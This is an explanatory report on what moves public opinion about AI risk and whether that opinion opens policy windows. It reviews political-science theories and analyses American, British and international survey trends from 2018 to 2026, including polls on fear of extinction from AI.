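# What moves public opinion about AI risk, and whether it opens or closes policy windows

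## What does it mean to say that public opinion opens a policy window?

Public opinion about artificial intelligence (AI) is what ordinary people believe and feel about the technology and what they want governments to do about it. Researchers know it mainly from surveys. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, drew on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies, the earliest from 2014. They concluded that Americans and Britons are on the whole more concerned than optimistic, though many people are both.

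Political scientists use the term "policy window" for a short period in which officials can adopt a policy that was stuck. To say that public opinion opened the window is to claim that opinion moved before officials acted, and that they would have acted differently, later, or not at all if it had not moved. Governments have begun to write rules for AI; the European Union, for example, proposed its AI Act in 2021 and finished it in 2024. If public concern about AI rose over the same period, the timing alone would not show that it led to these rules.

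### Concern, salience and support for regulation

Concern is how worried people say they are about AI in surveys. Dreksler and colleagues report that the share of Americans who said the increased use of AI left them more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. Giving that answer takes no effort, and a person can be sincerely worried about AI yet not think about it again until the next survey.

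Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with others. The standard survey question asks people to name the most important problem facing the nation. This is a harder test than asking whether they are concerned about AI, because they have to rank AI above inflation, crime and every other issue. The question also measures salience imperfectly. In *On the Salience of Political Issues*, the political scientist Christopher Wlezien (2003) pointed out that an issue can be important without being a problem, or a problem without being important. In the simplest form of his model, each person gives each issue a weight *b*, and the weights add up to one. If *S* is the policy the person wants and *Q* is the policy in place, then *b* × |*S* − *Q*| is how important a problem the issue is to that person. The person names the issue with the largest product.

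The share of people naming AI as the most important problem can rise because they care more about it, because policy has drifted away from what they want, or because some other problem has gone away. It can fall for the opposite reasons. In American data from 1973 to 2000, Wlezien found that mentions of the economy went up when the economy weakened. A recession could therefore reduce the share naming AI without anyone caring less about it.

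Support for regulation is the share of people who favour government rules on AI. A British survey in September 2023 asked whether the government was doing too little or too much to regulate AI; 60% said too little and 3% too much. People answer "too little" when they want stricter rules than they think they have, so that figure can fall after a new law passes even if nobody has changed their mind about how strict the rules should be. An October 2022 survey instead asked people whether they agreed that AI needs no regulation, and 71% disagreed. Answers to that question depend less on what the government has done lately.

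Someone may be very worried about AI and want a strict law, but vote entirely on the price of housing. A politician's position on AI is unlikely to affect that person's vote.

### How attention turns into policy

The American political scientist John Kingdon set out the idea of the policy window in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He described three mostly separate streams. In the problem stream, problems compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, sometimes long before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream includes the party balance in government, interest groups and the "national mood". A window opens when it becomes possible to join the streams, and people promoting a proposal, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, do much of the joining. Public opinion enters through the national mood, which *During Disaster*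 (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes as elected officials' perception of what the public prefers. Polls therefore matter only through officials' interpretation of them, which may be wrong.

Kingdon's account predicts that alarm about AI will produce very little without a drafted bill, and that the laws which do pass after a scare will have been drafted before it. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that many windows open but most close before anyone can use them, because attention shifts abruptly to another problem. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis relay a known criticism of the account, which is that researchers use the same terms but define them differently. The account can also become circular. If the only evidence that a window opened is that a law passed, the window explains nothing, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such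 as what officials were saying and attending to before the vote.

Kingdon thought that problems usually need a push to gain public and political attention. One kind of push is a focusing event, a sudden event that many people notice. In 1997 Thomas Birkland, who studies disaster policy, defined the term more narrowly. By his definition, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of harm, concentrates that harm on a place or a community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same moment. The event is only "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand which events will have an effect. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also draw attention but seldom change the law. DeLeo and colleagues say one reason is that opposing groups flood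 the debate on such divisive issues with their own versions of the problem. They add that policy windows tend to open after accumulated experience of the same problem rather than after a single event.

The release of a new chatbot fits Birkland's definition badly because it does no concentrated, visible harm, while an AI-run attack that shut down a city's hospitals would fit well. Much of what worries specialists falls between these cases and resembles the Covid-19 pandemic, which *During Disaster* does not count as a classic focusing event because it came on slowly and experts had expected it. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht argues that the most likely early catastrophes are engineered pandemics and cybercrime, and that AI's role in them may become clear only after a long investigation, when the political moment has passed. According to IAPP's *AI risks are here* (2026), Simon MacDougall,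 who moderated a panel at a 2026 conference, said that the biggest shock is not always the one that brings new rules, and that timing, press reaction and the way shocks combine all matter.

Anthony Downs gave a gloomier account in 1972, in an essay that the blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces at length. Downs held that attention to a domestic problem runs through five stages. First, only experts and interest groups are alarmed. Then the public discovers the problem, often through a dramatic series of events, and believes that somebody can fix it soon. Next, people realise what a solution would cost them, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem. Interest then declines, and finally the issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals. On this view, salience will spike and fall whether or not the danger has shrunk. But agencies and programmes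 that governments create during the alarm usually outlive it, and a problem that has been through the cycle keeps a higher average level of attention than it had before. The question after an AI scare is therefore whether salience falls all the way back to its old level or settles somewhat above it.

Downs also limited the cycle to problems that hurt a minority (usually under 15% of the population), stem from arrangements many people benefit from, and hold no lasting excitement. AI meets the second condition because many people benefit from convenient AI tools, but the other two are doubtful. Mass unemployment from automation would hurt more than a minority, and AI keeps producing exciting news, unlike traffic congestion, one of Downs's examples.

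In *The Public as Thermostat*, Wlezien (1995) modelled how opinion changes once government has acted. In the model, the public's wish for more of a policy is *R* = *P\** − *P*, where *P\** is the amount people want and *P* the amount they have. When government supplies more, *P* rises and *R* falls. This is called the thermostatic response, because a thermostat likewise stops calling for heat once the room is warm. Wlezien tested the model on American surveys that asked whether the country was spending too little or too much in different areas, and compared the answers with congressional appropriations from 1977 to 1991. Each 1% real rise in defence appropriations went with a fall of about 2.7 points in net support for more spending (the "too little" share minus the "too much" share). For social programmes the fall was only 0.18 points, and people responded to total social spending rather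 than to spending on each programme. The defence estimate rests on fifteen yearly observations, though it barely changed when Wlezien left out the years of fastest growth.

If the thermostatic model holds for AI, support for further regulation should fall after a major law passes and rise after one is repealed. But Wlezien expected this response only where policy is clearly defined and salient. AI rules have no yearly budget figure, and few people could name an AI rule. Stuart Soroka and Wlezien, in Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), explain that television and newspaper coverage tells the public which way policy is heading, which suggests that an AI law nobody reports would not reduce support for more regulation. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, by Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, confines the model to issues that divide the parties, so it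 may not apply to AI until AI becomes one of them. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that even people who agree with regulation adjust their attitudes to how adequate current efforts appear, which hints that a thermostatic response already exists. A proper test requires asking the public the same question before and after a law passes.

### What might have moved opinion

These accounts deal more with what follows a rise in worry than with what causes it. The possible causes are salient events, cues from party leaders and experts, and people's own use of AI, and they are hard to separate. For example, Dreksler and colleagues explain the jump in American concern between late 2022 and the summer of 2023 by mentioning more capable systems, more public attention and more personal experience, all of which grew together in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

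If an event changed public opinion, a tracker (a survey that repeats the same question in the same words) should show a shift between the last wave before the event and the first wave after it. The shift should be larger than the usual variation between waves, and larger among people who heard the news. A rise that began before the event would count against this explanation, as would a series of similar events that didn't change opinion.

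An elite cue is a signal from a politician, party, expert or company leader that people use to form their own view. Where party cues are at work, a party's supporters should shift towards its leaders' position after the leaders take it, and the other side's supporters should stay where they are or move the opposite way. If Democrats and Republicans shift in the same direction at the same time while their leaders disagree, party cues cannot be the main cause. Wlezien cites work by Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro which found that different groups of Americans usually do change their minds together in this way. Such shifts could still come from a warning by scientists or company heads that everyone hears.

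It is even harder to tell whether using AI changes people's views of its risks. If it does, people who start using AI should change their views more than similar people who don't. Finding that users are less worried than non-users is weak evidence that use reduces worry, because less worried people may be the first to try AI. Use could also move opinion in either direction, since new users may find the tool reassuringly dull or may discover how often it is wrong. If users and non-users shift by the same amount over the same months, something other than use is moving them both.

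### What each kind of survey can show

Most trackers are repeated cross-sections, which survey a new sample each time, so they can show whether and when overall opinion moved but not which people changed their minds. If concern stands at 50% in two successive years, it may be that nobody changed, or that a fifth of the public became worried while another fifth stopped worrying. A panel survey questions the same people again, so it can show, for example, that those who changed their minds had started using AI at work. It still cannot prove that using AI was the reason, since people choose whether to use it. Panels also lose members over time, and those who remain may start paying attention to AI because they are repeatedly asked about it.

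In a randomised experiment, people don't choose which message they see. Researchers show a news story or a politician's statement to a randomly chosen group, show the others something else or nothing, and compare the two groups' answers. The difference is the effect of the message. This can show that a message is able to change opinion, but not that it did so in ordinary life, because the experiment leaves out whether people would have come across the message, how many rival messages they would have seen with it, and whether the effect lasts a week.

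These limits affect existing research on attitudes to AI. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares survey waves from 2022 and 2023 and finds lower acceptance in the second. Two waves can place the fall within a period of about a year, but they can't show which of that year's many developments caused it. Longer series are scarce, and in April 2025 Dreksler and colleagues knew of no comprehensive, long-running American tracker of attitudes to AI. Small changes in wording also produce very different answers, so joining one pollster's 2021 figure to another's 2023 figure can create a false trend. Attitudes have a thinking, a feeling and an acting part, and Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, found that the vast majority of survey questions on AI address the thinking part. The data therefore mostly don't cover how people vote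 or what they complain about to their representatives.

### When opinion and policy move together

Suppose worry about AI rises in spring and a legislature passes a safety law in autumn. The change in opinion may have helped cause the law, because legislators saw the polls or heard from voters and feared the consequences of doing nothing. If so, opinion should shift before the bill's prospects improve, salience should rise along with concern, and legislators from the places where opinion moved most should be the most likely to switch their votes.

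Leaders may instead have moved both public opinion and policy. A president or a party decides that AI is a danger and says so repeatedly, their supporters adopt the view, and the same leaders introduce the bill. Public support would look just as strong in the polls, and the bill's sponsors would surely cite it, but it would not have caused the bill. If this is what happened, the speeches should predate the shift in the polls, and the shift should be concentrated among the leaders' own supporters.

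Alternatively, one event may have moved both public opinion and policy. This is almost always possible with a focusing event, because Birkland's definition requires that officials and the public learn of it together. Ministers who have just watched an AI system break into a power company may legislate because they are alarmed themselves or because of a private briefing, regardless of public opinion. If so, opinion and policy should move nearly at once, and officials who never face voters, such as central bankers, should react about as strongly as those who do.

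Political scientists have compared polls with later laws on many issues, but such comparisons cannot by themselves tell these apart, and careless dating makes the problem worse. Wlezien criticised an earlier study of defence spending for averaging each year's polls into one figure. The public had mostly reacted to a budget by the December after Congress passed it, so the yearly average hid the effect of policy on opinion and exaggerated the effect of opinion on policy. The same error could easily occur in studies of AI laws, where the incident, the speech, the poll and the vote may be only weeks apart.

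Dates sometimes settle part of the question. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before the boom in generative AI, so the change in attitudes that followed cannot have put the Act on the agenda. It could still have affected the final text or how fast negotiators finished it. Looking only at dates can also make us miss the influence of opinion. A politician who expects the public to be furious after the first serious AI accident may act beforehand, while the polls are flat. Policy would then have responded to expected opinion, even though current opinion had not changed.

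## How has American opinion about AI risk changed since 2018?

Matching shifts in opinion to laws requires knowing when opinion shifted. Three pollsters have repeated a general question to Americans about AI's dangers since 2023 or earlier: Pew Research Center, Gallup and YouGov. Quinnipiac University and the Annenberg Public Policy Center have each repeated one over a shorter period.

Pew Research Center (2025) recruits its panel by drawing residential addresses at random, which gives nearly every adult in the country a chance of selection. YouGov picks from people who have volunteered for its online panel, then weights their answers to match the population on age, race, education, past vote and similar traits. If volunteers differ from other Americans in ways the weighting doesn't correct for, YouGov's percentages will be off, though probably by a similar amount each time.

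### The 2018 baseline

The fullest early picture comes from a 2018 survey by the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, reported in *General attitudes toward AI* (2019). They told respondents that AI means computer systems that do tasks or make decisions that usually need human intelligence. They then showed each person five uses of AI, drawn at random from a list of 14 that included translation and disease diagnosis. When asked how much they supported or opposed developing AI, 41% of respondents supported it, 22% opposed it, 28% did neither and 10% didn't know.

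Zhang and Dafoe report that other polls from the time found opinion to be more positive or more divided. A 2017 Morning Consult poll found that 51% supported continuing AI research and 31% opposed it. In a 2018 survey by Northeastern University and Gallup, 77% expected AI to have a positive effect on how people live and work over the next ten years, and 23% expected a negative one.

In 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, Americans did not see AI as a pressing danger. Zhang and Dafoe asked people to rate some of 15 global risks for likelihood and impact over the next ten years, and respondents rated harm from AI among the less likely and less severe. They were more pessimistic about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost every economically relevant task better than the typical human. A third expected it to turn out badly, with 12% expecting an extremely bad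 outcome, possibly human extinction, and another 21% expecting a bad one on balance. According to the survey's *Executive summary*, 31% supported building such machines and 27% opposed it, and the median respondent gave a 54% chance that they would exist by 2028.

Pew, Gallup and YouGov have tracked different questions from Zhang and Dafoe's, so the 41% cannot be the first point on any of their trend lines.

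### The step in 2023

Pew asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The dates and overall results in the table come from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), and the results by age group come from McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). All figures are percentages.

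| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 Nov 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 | 41 |
| 12–18 Dec 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 | 43 |
| 31 Jul–6 Aug 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 | 59 |
| 12–18 Aug 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 | 56 |
| 9–15 Jun 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 52 |
| 22–28 Jun 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 | 47 |

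The 2021 question also explained that AI programs learn tasks people normally do, such as recognising speech or pictures. The explanation probably made little difference, since the result moved by one point after Pew dropped it.

Concern jumped in 2023, as Dreksler and colleagues pointed out, and has stayed within two points of the new level since. Pew did not ask the question between December 2022 and the end of July 2023, so its surveys can only place the jump somewhere in those seven and a half months. Jason Jones's daily survey series is better suited to dating the jump and finding its cause. Unlike Pew's, Gallup's and YouGov's main questions can't show the jump because they start in 2023.

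### How big a change has to be

Two random samples will differ a little even if nobody has changed their mind. The standard error of the difference between two polls is

SE = √( d₁·p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + d₂·p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here *p* is the share of people who gave a particular answer and *n* is the number of people interviewed. The design effect, *d*, is the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the variance, compared with a simple random sample of the same size. If opinion has not changed, the measured difference will be smaller than 1.96 × SE about 95% of the time.

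In June 2026 Pew interviewed 3,488 people and published a margin of error of ±1.8 points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 1.66 points, and (1.8/1.66)² is roughly 1.2, so *d* is about 1.2. Suppose that Pew had interviewed only 3,488 people in December 2022 and in August 2023 as well. For the change from 38% to 52%,

SE = √( 1.2 × 0.38 × 0.62/3,488 + 1.2 × 0.52 × 0.48/3,488 ) ≈ 0.013

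or 1.3 points. Chance could then account for a difference of about 2.5 points, and the actual difference is 14. Opinion really changed.

The same calculation for the change from 50% in 2025 to 52% in 2026 also gives a standard error of 1.3 points and a margin of error of about 2.6 points, which is larger than the two-point rise. Rounding adds more uncertainty, since the unrounded gap between the published figures could be anywhere from one to three points. The rise may be real, but Pew's data aren't precise enough to confirm it.

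In YouGov's polls of about 1,100 people each, two results near 50% have to differ by five or six points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Many headlines about rising or falling fear of AI are based on smaller differences. The five-or-six-point threshold assumes a design effect of 1.7, which comes from the August 2025 poll published as YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The weights in that poll had a mean of one and a standard deviation of 0.851, and a common approximation for the design effect is one plus the square of that standard deviation.

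### The flat line hides opposite movements

Pew's overall figure for concern about AI was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, but concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. The changes in the other two age groups were small, and overall the changes nearly cancelled out.

Figures for age groups vary more by chance than the total does because the samples are smaller. If about 500 people under 30 answered each time, a change in that group needs to be nearly seven points to be distinguishable from sampling error. The rise from 47% to 55% in the last year is just above that threshold, and the rise from 39% in 2024 is well above it. McClain and Park emphasize that, for the first time, a majority of young adults are more concerned than excited. They say less about people aged 50 to 64, whose concern has dropped in every survey since 2023. A politician who looked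 only at the total would miss both changes.

The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce jobs rose in most age groups. McClain and Park report that 71% of adults in June 2026 thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. The seven-point increase among all adults is about three times what chance would produce.

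### Gallup: two years of improvement, then a reversal

In a yearly survey, Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% chose more harm, up from 31% in 2025 and close to the 40% of 2023. Another 52% chose equal amounts and 9% chose more good. The share who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% after rising gradually for two years, but it is still above its 2023 and 2024 levels. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years rose from 73% to 79%.

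Gallup and Pew both measured high worry about AI in 2023, and their results agree again in 2026, but they differ in between. By 2025, Gallup's respondents had become noticeably less negative, while Pew's were as concerned as ever. The pollsters' different questions may explain the gap. Someone who decides that AI's harms and benefits are about equal no longer counts as negative in Gallup's poll, but can still feel more uneasy than excited.

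Gallup also found that young adults became more negative about AI before everyone else did. The share of people aged 18 to 29 who answered "more harm" was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. That share was ten points below the whole public's in 2023 and is now eight points above it. Young adults' trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30% to 20% in one year. Pew asked a different question of a different sample and found the same shift in this age group, so it is probably not a quirk of either survey.

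### YouGov's extinction question

In April 2023, shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on some AI development, YouGov began asking people how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In the first poll, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), 19% of 20,810 adults were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. A few days later, a second poll of 1,000 citizens with a changed questionnaire also found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned.

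The total then fell. YouGov measured 43% in November 2023 among 1,989 adults, and YouGov (2024) reported 39% the following March. It was 36% in December 2024 and 37% in March 2025. At the end of June 2025, YouGov (2025) found 43% again, with 16% of all respondents very concerned.

The fall from 46% to 36% is much larger than chance would explain. The rebound from 37% to 43% only just exceeds the margin of error for the difference, which is 5.3 points given samples of 1,132 and 1,112 respondents and a design effect of 1.7. The rebound looks more likely to be real because answers to another question moved the same way. The share of Americans who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March, 41% in April and 47% in June.

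Liberals and conservatives gave similar answers to the extinction question in 2023, but by September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned, compared with 44% of conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

### When did the new rise begin?

Polls differ on whether and when concern about AI began to rise again. YouGov's figures turned upward in the first half of 2025. Gallup's were still near their low in its 2025 survey but had risen by the next one. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that, between its polls of April 2025 and March 2026, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, and the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. Pew's overall figure shows no new rise.

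When pollsters ask how AI makes people feel, the answers have hardly changed since 2023, but when they ask what AI will do to society, daily life or jobs, the answers have become more negative. Pew's question is of the first kind, and so is a YouGov question that asks people to tick feelings from a list. In the March 2025 poll published as YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 47% ticked "concerned", and the same share did a year later in YouGov's *AI* (2026). The share who ticked "skeptical" fell from 44% to 38%. One reason for the difference between the two kinds of question may be that Pew's answer options don't distinguish degrees of concern. A person who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is badly frightened now will give the same answer both times.

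Some of the rise also came from people who previously had no opinion. On Quinnipiac's daily-life question, the "more harm" share rose by 11 points, while the "more good" share fell by four and the share giving no opinion fell by seven, from 18% to 11%.

Concern has not risen steadily either. In YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), a January poll, 44% expected AI to have positive or neutral effects on society, compared with 42% the previous June, which suggests little further souring in those months. In February, YouGov (2026) found that 63% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, not significantly different from September 2025.

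*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, differs from the other surveys in following the same people over time, with 1,241 answering in both February–March and June–July. The share expecting AI to affect the country negatively over ten years went from 41.9% to 39.5%, a change well inside the margin of error. Comparing each person's two answers gives a fall of 1.4 points, with a 95% interval from −5.1 to +2.3. Opposition to new data centers in the respondent's own area, by contrast, rose from 49% to 61% over the same four months.

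Workers' worry about their own jobs changed little between 2023 and 2025, then rose in Quinnipiac's 2026 poll. YouGov found that 35% of workers feared losing their job or hours to AI in both July 2023 and June 2025. Quinnipiac asks employed people whether they are concerned that AI may make their job obsolete, and 24% were in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. In all of these polls, far more people expect AI to destroy jobs in general than fear for their own.

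### What wording does to the fear of extinction

YouGov's 46% figure became well known and drew immediate criticism. In the first April 2023 poll, the extinction question came last, after one on whether AI would overtake human intelligence and one that quoted the open letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". Those questions might have primed people to be afraid, so YouGov ran the second poll without them before the extinction question. It asked first about human extinction from any cause, then whether AI or any of eight other possible causes could bring it about. It asked about concern over AI only among those who did not call extinction from AI impossible. The share who were concerned was again 46%, so question order had not pushed the figure up.

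In the second poll, only 43% of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race in general, yet 46% were concerned about AI ending it and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone concerned about AI ending humanity should also be concerned about humanity ending. YouGov attributes this to people being more likely to express concern when a question names a specific cause. The 25% who were concerned about an alien invasion wiping out humanity are a useful floor for this style of question, and make the 46% for AI look less dramatic.

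Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, also faulted the question about concern, because people who say they are concerned about a possibility may mean that it is likely, that it would be terrible, or that they often worry about it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million could sincerely answer "very concerned". YouGov's separate question on likelihood, to which 44% answered "very" or "somewhat" likely, did not specify a time frame, so respondents may have been thinking of the distant future.

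Later that April, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults about each part of the question separately and adjusted the results to match the population. In their daily lives, 72% said they worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all. Nine percent thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% thought it was within fifty. Asked to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. Because people might hide a belief that sounds extreme, Rethink Priorities also asked respondents to guess how many Americans thought extinction from AI was likely. For the ten-year question, the median guess was 13%, not far above the 9% who said they thought so themselves.

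These answers all come from the same month, and a writer could honestly report that 46%, 22%, 9% or 4% of Americans feared extinction from AI. Later polls vary in the same way. In August 2025, YouGov let respondents choose up to three likely causes of extinction, and 16% chose AI (2% chose alien invasion). In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). When YouGov replaced AI with "a technology" in early 2026, 41% were concerned, though that wording also covers nuclear weapons and should have drawn more concern than AI alone.

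Many respondents probably had no settled view before they were polled. Android Central (2025) reported on a YouGov poll for Yahoo in which most people thought AI would destroy humanity one day, and 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. A person can hold both beliefs, but it seems more likely that some respondents agreed with whatever statement they were shown.

Views of AI in general are just as sensitive to how the question is asked. In January 2023, a Monmouth University poll described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and 9% of respondents expected it to do more good than harm, while 41% expected more harm. Three months later, a Rethink Priorities poll omitted that description and offered more answer options, and 48% expected more good while 31% expected more harm. The 39-point difference in the share expecting more good probably reflects the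 change in questions more than a change in opinion.

Support for a pause on AI development held up better. YouGov randomly gave each person in its second April sample one of three versions of the question. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the letter's case for a pause and 60% with both sides' arguments. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, but each version went to only about 333 people, too few to detect a difference of less than about seven points. Rethink Priorities found 51% support using a more neutral text.

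A flawed question can still track change. If the ambiguity in YouGov's wording adds 20 points every time, it doesn't affect the difference between two results. The fall from 46% in April 2023 to 36% and the recovery to 43% are therefore fair evidence that concern fell and then rose, even though the 46% is poor evidence that nearly half of Americans expected AI to kill everyone. This works only if people keep understanding the question in the same way, and over the longer run they may not have. When Zhang and Dafoe asked in 2018 which products used AI, majorities said that virtual assistants, social robots and driverless cars did, and that Google Search, Google Translate and Netflix recommendations did not. People answering in 2026 have chatbots in mind, so some of the change since 2018 in how Americans feel about AI must come from a change in what they think AI is.

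## Has opinion moved the same way in other countries?

The widest comparison is the AI Monitor from the research company Ipsos (2025), which has asked people in about 30 countries the same questions every year since 2022. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, tracks change in only 17 countries, which were surveyed in 2022 and again at the end of 2024. Britain's Office for National Statistics, or ONS (2026), has an official series that begins in November 2023.

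### Worry jumped in most countries between 2022 and 2023

Ipsos asks whether people agree that products and services using AI make them nervous. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, gives yearly averages of 39% in 2022, before the public launch of ChatGPT, and 52% in 2023. The average has barely changed since, at 50% in 2024 and 53% in 2025.

The average stayed flat from 2023 to 2025, with or without the countries added later. The list of countries varies from year to year, which could distort the averages, but the 29 countries in all three surveys averaged 51.5%, 50.4% and 52.6%.

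Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the latest survey, covers 32 countries. It concludes that attitudes have changed little since a sudden shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which Ipsos attributes to ChatGPT. About as many people were excited by AI as were nervous about it, as in 2025. In the 2026 survey, 54% said AI products had already changed their lives, compared with 52% the year before. ChatGPT is a plausible cause of the earlier shift, but more than a year passed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Swiss and Dutch studies from before and after ChatGPT's launch can date the change more closely.

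The average share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52% in 2022 to 54% in 2023 and 55% in 2024, even though nervousness jumped by 13 points in 2023. For 2025, Ipsos published 56%, but Stanford HAI gives 59% and presents it as a rise in optimism. Stanford's figures include China, which the published Ipsos report for 2025 leaves out and where about 83% saw more benefits than drawbacks in 2024. China can't explain the whole gap, because adding one country to 30 could not lift the average from 56% to 59% even if every Chinese respondent had agreed. In the 30 countries Ipsos reported, the average rose by less than two points between 2024 and 2025.

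The averages also conceal a good deal of movement in single countries, as this selection from the Ipsos figures shows (all percentages).

| Country | Nervous, 2023 | Nervous, 2024 | Nervous, 2025 | More benefits, 2023 | More benefits, 2024 | More benefits, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 63 | 64 | 64 | 37 | 39 | 42 |
| Great Britain | 65 | 64 | 61 | 46 | 46 | 43 |
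| Germany | 46 | 44 | 46 | 42 | 47 | 49 |
| Netherlands | 50 | 49 | 52 | 43 | 36 | 43 |
| Hungary | 46 | 44 | 55 | 47 | 51 | 48 |
| India | 58 | 51 | 65 | 65 | 62 | 67 |
| Colombia | 45 | 48 | 56 | 65 | 66 | 58 |
| Indonesia | 48 | 48 | 43 | 78 | 80 | 85 |
| Japan | 23 | 25 | 29 | 52 | 48 | 48 |

In 2025 Ipsos interviewed 23,216 people, or about 770 per country. With samples of that size, results from two years can differ by five points by chance, and by more after weighting. Most of the changes in the table are too small to interpret, including the British ones and the seven-point Dutch dip of 2024, which is only just outside the margin. India's 14-point rise in nervousness in one year is real unless Ipsos changed how it found its respondents. The rises of eight to eleven points in Hungary, Colombia and Chile are probably real too. These countries were less nervous than the United States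 and Britain in 2024, so by 2025 some of the gap had closed.

The American rows match the flat line in Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) and the improvement Gallup measured between 2023 and 2025.

### The countries asked twice about trust

The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed people in 17 countries about their trust in AI and their emotions toward it in 2022, before ChatGPT, and again between November 2024 and January 2025. On average across those countries, the share who felt at least moderately worried about AI rose from 49% to 62%. The share who saw AI systems as trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%, and the share willing to rely on them fell from 52% to 43% (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025).

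Worry rose in 15 of the 17 countries. In Brazil it went from 49% to 75%, and in Israel, Estonia, the Netherlands and Finland it rose by 21 to 26 points. The share of Japanese willing to rely on AI fell from 43% to 21%. The share of people excited about AI rose from 57% to 75% in South Korea but fell from 58% to 35% in France.

The University of Queensland's *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier study in the same series, found that trust in AI had increased since 2020 in Australia, Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany. So the losses after 2022 reversed a trend, at least in those five countries.

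Ipsos put nervousness about AI in Brazil at 51% in 2023 and 46% in 2025, which suggests that worry rose in one step rather than gradually. If the two surveys measure roughly the same feeling, nearly all of Brazil's increase came before Ipsos's 2023 survey.

### Britain's rise since 2024

The ONS series has the best samples of any outside the United States. For the June 2026 survey, the ONS drew 8,710 households at random from people who had completed one of two earlier official surveys, and 3,510 individuals took part. The share of adults in Great Britain who thought AI brought more risks than benefits was 26% in November 2023, 25% in August 2024 and 38% in June 2026. Assuming a similar sample in 2024, chance would account for a difference of about three points, even with a generous allowance for weighting.

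The share answering "don't know" fell from 12% in 2023 to 10% in 2024 and 5% in 2026. People who had no view may have formed a negative one, which would raise the "more risks" figure without anyone changing their mind.

1. Leave out the don't-knows. Among people with a view, the share seeing more risks was 25/90, or 28%, in 2024 and 38/95, or 40%, in 2026. The rise is 12 points, almost as large as before.
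2. Assume the extreme case, in which the whole five-point fall in "don't know" since August 2024 went to "more risks". That explains five of the 13 points. The other eight must come from a fall in the combined share who saw equal risks and benefits or more benefits.

The fall in "don't know" therefore explains somewhere between one and five points of the rise. Quinnipiac's American polls showed a similar pattern.

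A second problem is that ONS has changed the definition of AI that respondents read before answering. Unlike the August 2024 version, the current one mentions self-driving vehicles and says that AI can perform human tasks "either independently or in cooperation" with people. Both changes could make AI sound riskier. On another question, the share of adults who disagreed that AI would benefit them was 14% in November 2023, 20% in August 2025 and 27% in June 2026. The last two groups read the same definition, so the new wording doesn't explain the rise between them, though it may have contributed to the earlier one. Over the whole period, the share who expected to benefit hardly moved (38%, then 36%), while the share who neither agreed nor disagreed fell from 47% to 37%.

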